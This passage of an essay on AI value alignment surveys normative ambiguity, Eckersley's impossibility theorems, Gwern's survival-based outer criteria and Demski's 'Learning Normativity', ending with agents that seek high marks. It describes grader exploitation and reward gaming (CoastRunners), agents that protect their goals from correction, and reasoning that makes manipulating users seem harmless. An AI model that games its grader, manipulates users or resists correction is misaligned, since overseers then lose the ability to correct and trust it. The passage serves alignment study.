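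There may also be no single θ to find. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, more data wouldn't settle which request should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual ways of training language models on preferences don't even update the estimate after release. The model keeps acting on the preferences that developers collected, even as its users and the world change.

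### Objectives that leave some outcomes unranked

An unknown objective might also fail to rank every outcome. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for this from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One of the theorems he uses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, works roughly like this:

1. Start with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 100.
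2. Raise them to 101 and add a million people with a welfare of 1. This seems no worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
3. Give everyone a welfare of 2. This seems at least as good, because it is equal and nearly everyone gains.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

But it also seems that an outcome with 1,000 excellent lives is at least as good as one with any number of lives barely worth living. The first outcome is then at least as good as the last, even though no step made things worse and the final step made them better. Any complete and consistent ranking must reject one of these four judgements.

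A system that learns its objective from people still has this problem, because people's judgements already conflict. Eckersley suggests two ways to represent the conflict. One is to leave some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four must then be undecided, because any three together settle the fourth. The other is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

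Some philosophers give up one of the judgements, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree about it. If he is right, some changes to a criterion are neither improvements nor mistakes, because nothing determines which version is better.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and Arbital's argument counts against it if the agent averages over the possible rankings. The conjecture is more plausible if the agent follows a rule he suggests, acting only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best and otherwise asking for supervision.

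### Survival as the final test

An evaluator could instead base the final judgement on real outcomes. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with two levels of criteria. The outer criterion is slow but hard to fake, such as bankruptcy, death or losing a match. The inner criteria are fast and detailed but may be wrong. A company might judge its managers by the number of daily users, but eventually it has to make a profit. On this view, an inner criterion has improved if those who use it survive or win more often.

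The inner criteria are necessary because the outer one gives so little information. A business makes millions of decisions, and whether it goes bankrupt is only one piece of information about all of them. Gwern cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's example of an agent that plays 100 games of Pong, making 200 decisions in each, and wins 12. A basic learning method encourages all 2,400 decisions in the wins and discourages all 17,600 in the losses, including many good ones. This works because good decisions are more common in winning games, but it takes thousands of games.

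A system that Google DeepMind built to play a capture-the-flag video game combined evolving internal rewards with a fixed test of whether agents won. Each of 30 agents learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect plenty of points this way while its team lost. After each set of matches, population-based training copied the best agents, selected only by whether they won.

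An outer criterion also has to be impossible to ignore. Gwern argues that pain plays this role for the body, and describes attempts to give patients who couldn't feel pain an artificial substitute. Researchers built gloves and socks that warned of dangerous heat or pressure, but the patients ignored them. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

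The main weakness of this approach is that survival may not be what the evaluator wants, in which case it is just another proxy. Winning is the whole point of capture-the-flag, but profit is only part of what people want from companies. Gwern acknowledges that large firms can survive through monopoly or influence over regulators. Selection can also undo safeguards at the inner level, as it did when population-based training led short-sighted forecasters to influence later questions.

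Selection may also bring little improvement. Gwern notes that a company like Sears can take decades to die. Successful companies can't copy themselves exactly, so whatever made them successful often doesn't spread. As a result, the average company may be little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology. Selection eventually removes the worst inner criteria, but only where the evaluator can tolerate the failures. A developer can let game-playing agents lose thousands of matches, but waiting to see which power grids collapse is not an acceptable way to choose their safety rules.

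### Keeping every level open to correction

The alignment researcher Abram Demski denies that there has to be a final test. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he compares the problem to learning a language. Children learn correct English from the speech they hear, grammar rules, and fluent speakers' judgments together. The speech includes mistakes, the rules have exceptions, and the speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence, and none of these sources defines correct English. Demski thinks AI systems should similarly learn how to behave from norms that people negotiate among themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related proposal that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them.

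In Demski's account of the regress, designers who can't write down what people value can have the system learn it, but then they must specify how it should learn. They can have it learn that too, and so on, but each step leaves something new to specify, even though it helps. His response is to let the system learn at every level and apply what it learns at one level to the others.

Suppose people rate a medical assistant's answers. At the lowest level, the assistant learns which answers are good. At the next level, it learns how to interpret the ratings, for example by noticing that one rater is careless just before lunch. At the level above that, it learns how to assess claims about raters. People can't give feedback on every level, so the assistant has to rely on lessons that apply to many levels, such as a preference for simple explanations.

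For this to work, the system must be able to reinterpret old feedback. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an answer is sound, and a rater who is right nine times out of ten says it isn't. The probability falls to 10 percent. If the assistant later learns that the rater was guessing, it should go back to 50 percent. It can do this only if it stored the rating as evidence that might be wrong rather than as a fact.

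People must also be able to criticise how the system reaches its answers, which Demski calls process-level feedback. For example, an assistant might assume that whatever a user approves of is good for the user. This assumption predicts the user's ratings very well, so no rating will count against it. But it makes manipulating the user seem harmless. A person could still tell the assistant that this reasoning is wrong.

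The assistant should then become suspicious of similar ideas, but standard Bayesian learning doesn't do this. Suppose a bad hypothesis and a close variant of it each have a probability of 20 percent. Ruling out the first raises the variant to 25 percent, because the remaining probabilities must still add up to 100 percent. A separate overseer could learn to recognise bad hypotheses, but Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, points out that nobody would then correct the overseer. Demski wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the parts that handle feedback. This is hard to define, because a hypothesis about which hypotheses to trust could affect how much the system trusts that same hypothesis.

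Demski counts a revision as an improvement if it corrects an error that someone can point out. He is looking for a system that would take into account any better way of learning that someone could describe to it, so that nobody could knowingly improve on it.

Demski's own first design fell short of this. It uses quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few percent of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Each option is a package containing an answer and a method for choosing further packages. Packages select other packages until further rounds change nothing. Demski identifies two main faults. The effect of each piece of feedback is fixed when people give it, so the system can't reinterpret it later. Also, harmful packages at the start could choose innocent-looking but dangerous successors and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to correct. Feedback therefore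 couldn't properly reach the initial set of packages, which had become a top level.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the proposal on the Alignment Forum in 2021. They doubt that language has a single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow different norms. They also argue that learning what feedback really means restates the regress, because feedback about meaning can be wrong too. Combining all the levels works only if together they contain a finite amount of useful information. If each level corrected half the error left by the one below, five levels would remove 97 percent of the original error. But if higher levels mattered more and more, no number of levels would be enough. A system that examines itself also depends heavily on its starting point, and two such systems might settle on different norms.

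The last objection seems the most serious, because a system with a bad enough starting point could misread every correction. The reviewers treat these objections as open problems, not as reasons to abandon the research. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* accepts that designers can't avoid all assumptions. The aim is to keep them from assuming more than they mean to, which happens when they intend a formula as a rough guide and the system treats it as an exact definition of what is good.

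This is a good reply to the regress. Every revision relies on something the evaluator isn't revising at the time, but different revisions can rely on different things. Ofqual used the National Reference Test to check exam grades, and pupils' reports of their own effort to check the test. It can question either source when it has a reason to, without treating either as final. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that does this reliably at every level.

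### Agents that do not seek high marks

Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to build an agent whose goal is to get high marks from a grader, however good the grader is. A pupil who wants to understand maths and a pupil who wants high marks from her teacher will both study hard at first. As the second pupil gets to know the teacher's habits, she starts looking for answers that exploit them. If the teacher gets stricter, she just looks harder. The first pupil never looks for such answers, because fooling the teacher wouldn't help her understand maths.

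The problem gets worse as the agent considers more plans. Suppose a grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an agent picks the highest-rated plan from a set of equally good ones. On average, the grader overrates the chosen plan by about 15 points if the agent considers 10 plans, 32 points if it considers 1,000 and 49 points if it considers a million. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. An agent that knows how the grader works can also look for its errors directly.

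The objection concerns what the trained agent wants, and it doesn't rule out using graders in training. An imperfect grader can still be useful there, just as imperfect marks can help a pupil come to care about maths. It has to be good enough to instil the right goals, but it doesn't have to withstand a capable agent that is trying to fool it. Revising the grader is useful only if it brings the agent's goals closer to what the evaluator wants.

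It is hard to tell which kind of agent the training has produced. As long as good work gets good marks, both kinds behave alike and earn the same reward. Process-level feedback might distinguish them, but only if people can see how the agent reasons. An agent can also game a score without wanting high marks. The CoastRunners agent did so because training reinforced actions that earned points.

An agent that cares about something other than marks may still care about slightly the wrong thing. It would also have a reason to protect its goals from change, like the rock-collecting agent that walked around its user. The evaluator would still need to be able to correct the agent and to know which corrections were improvements.
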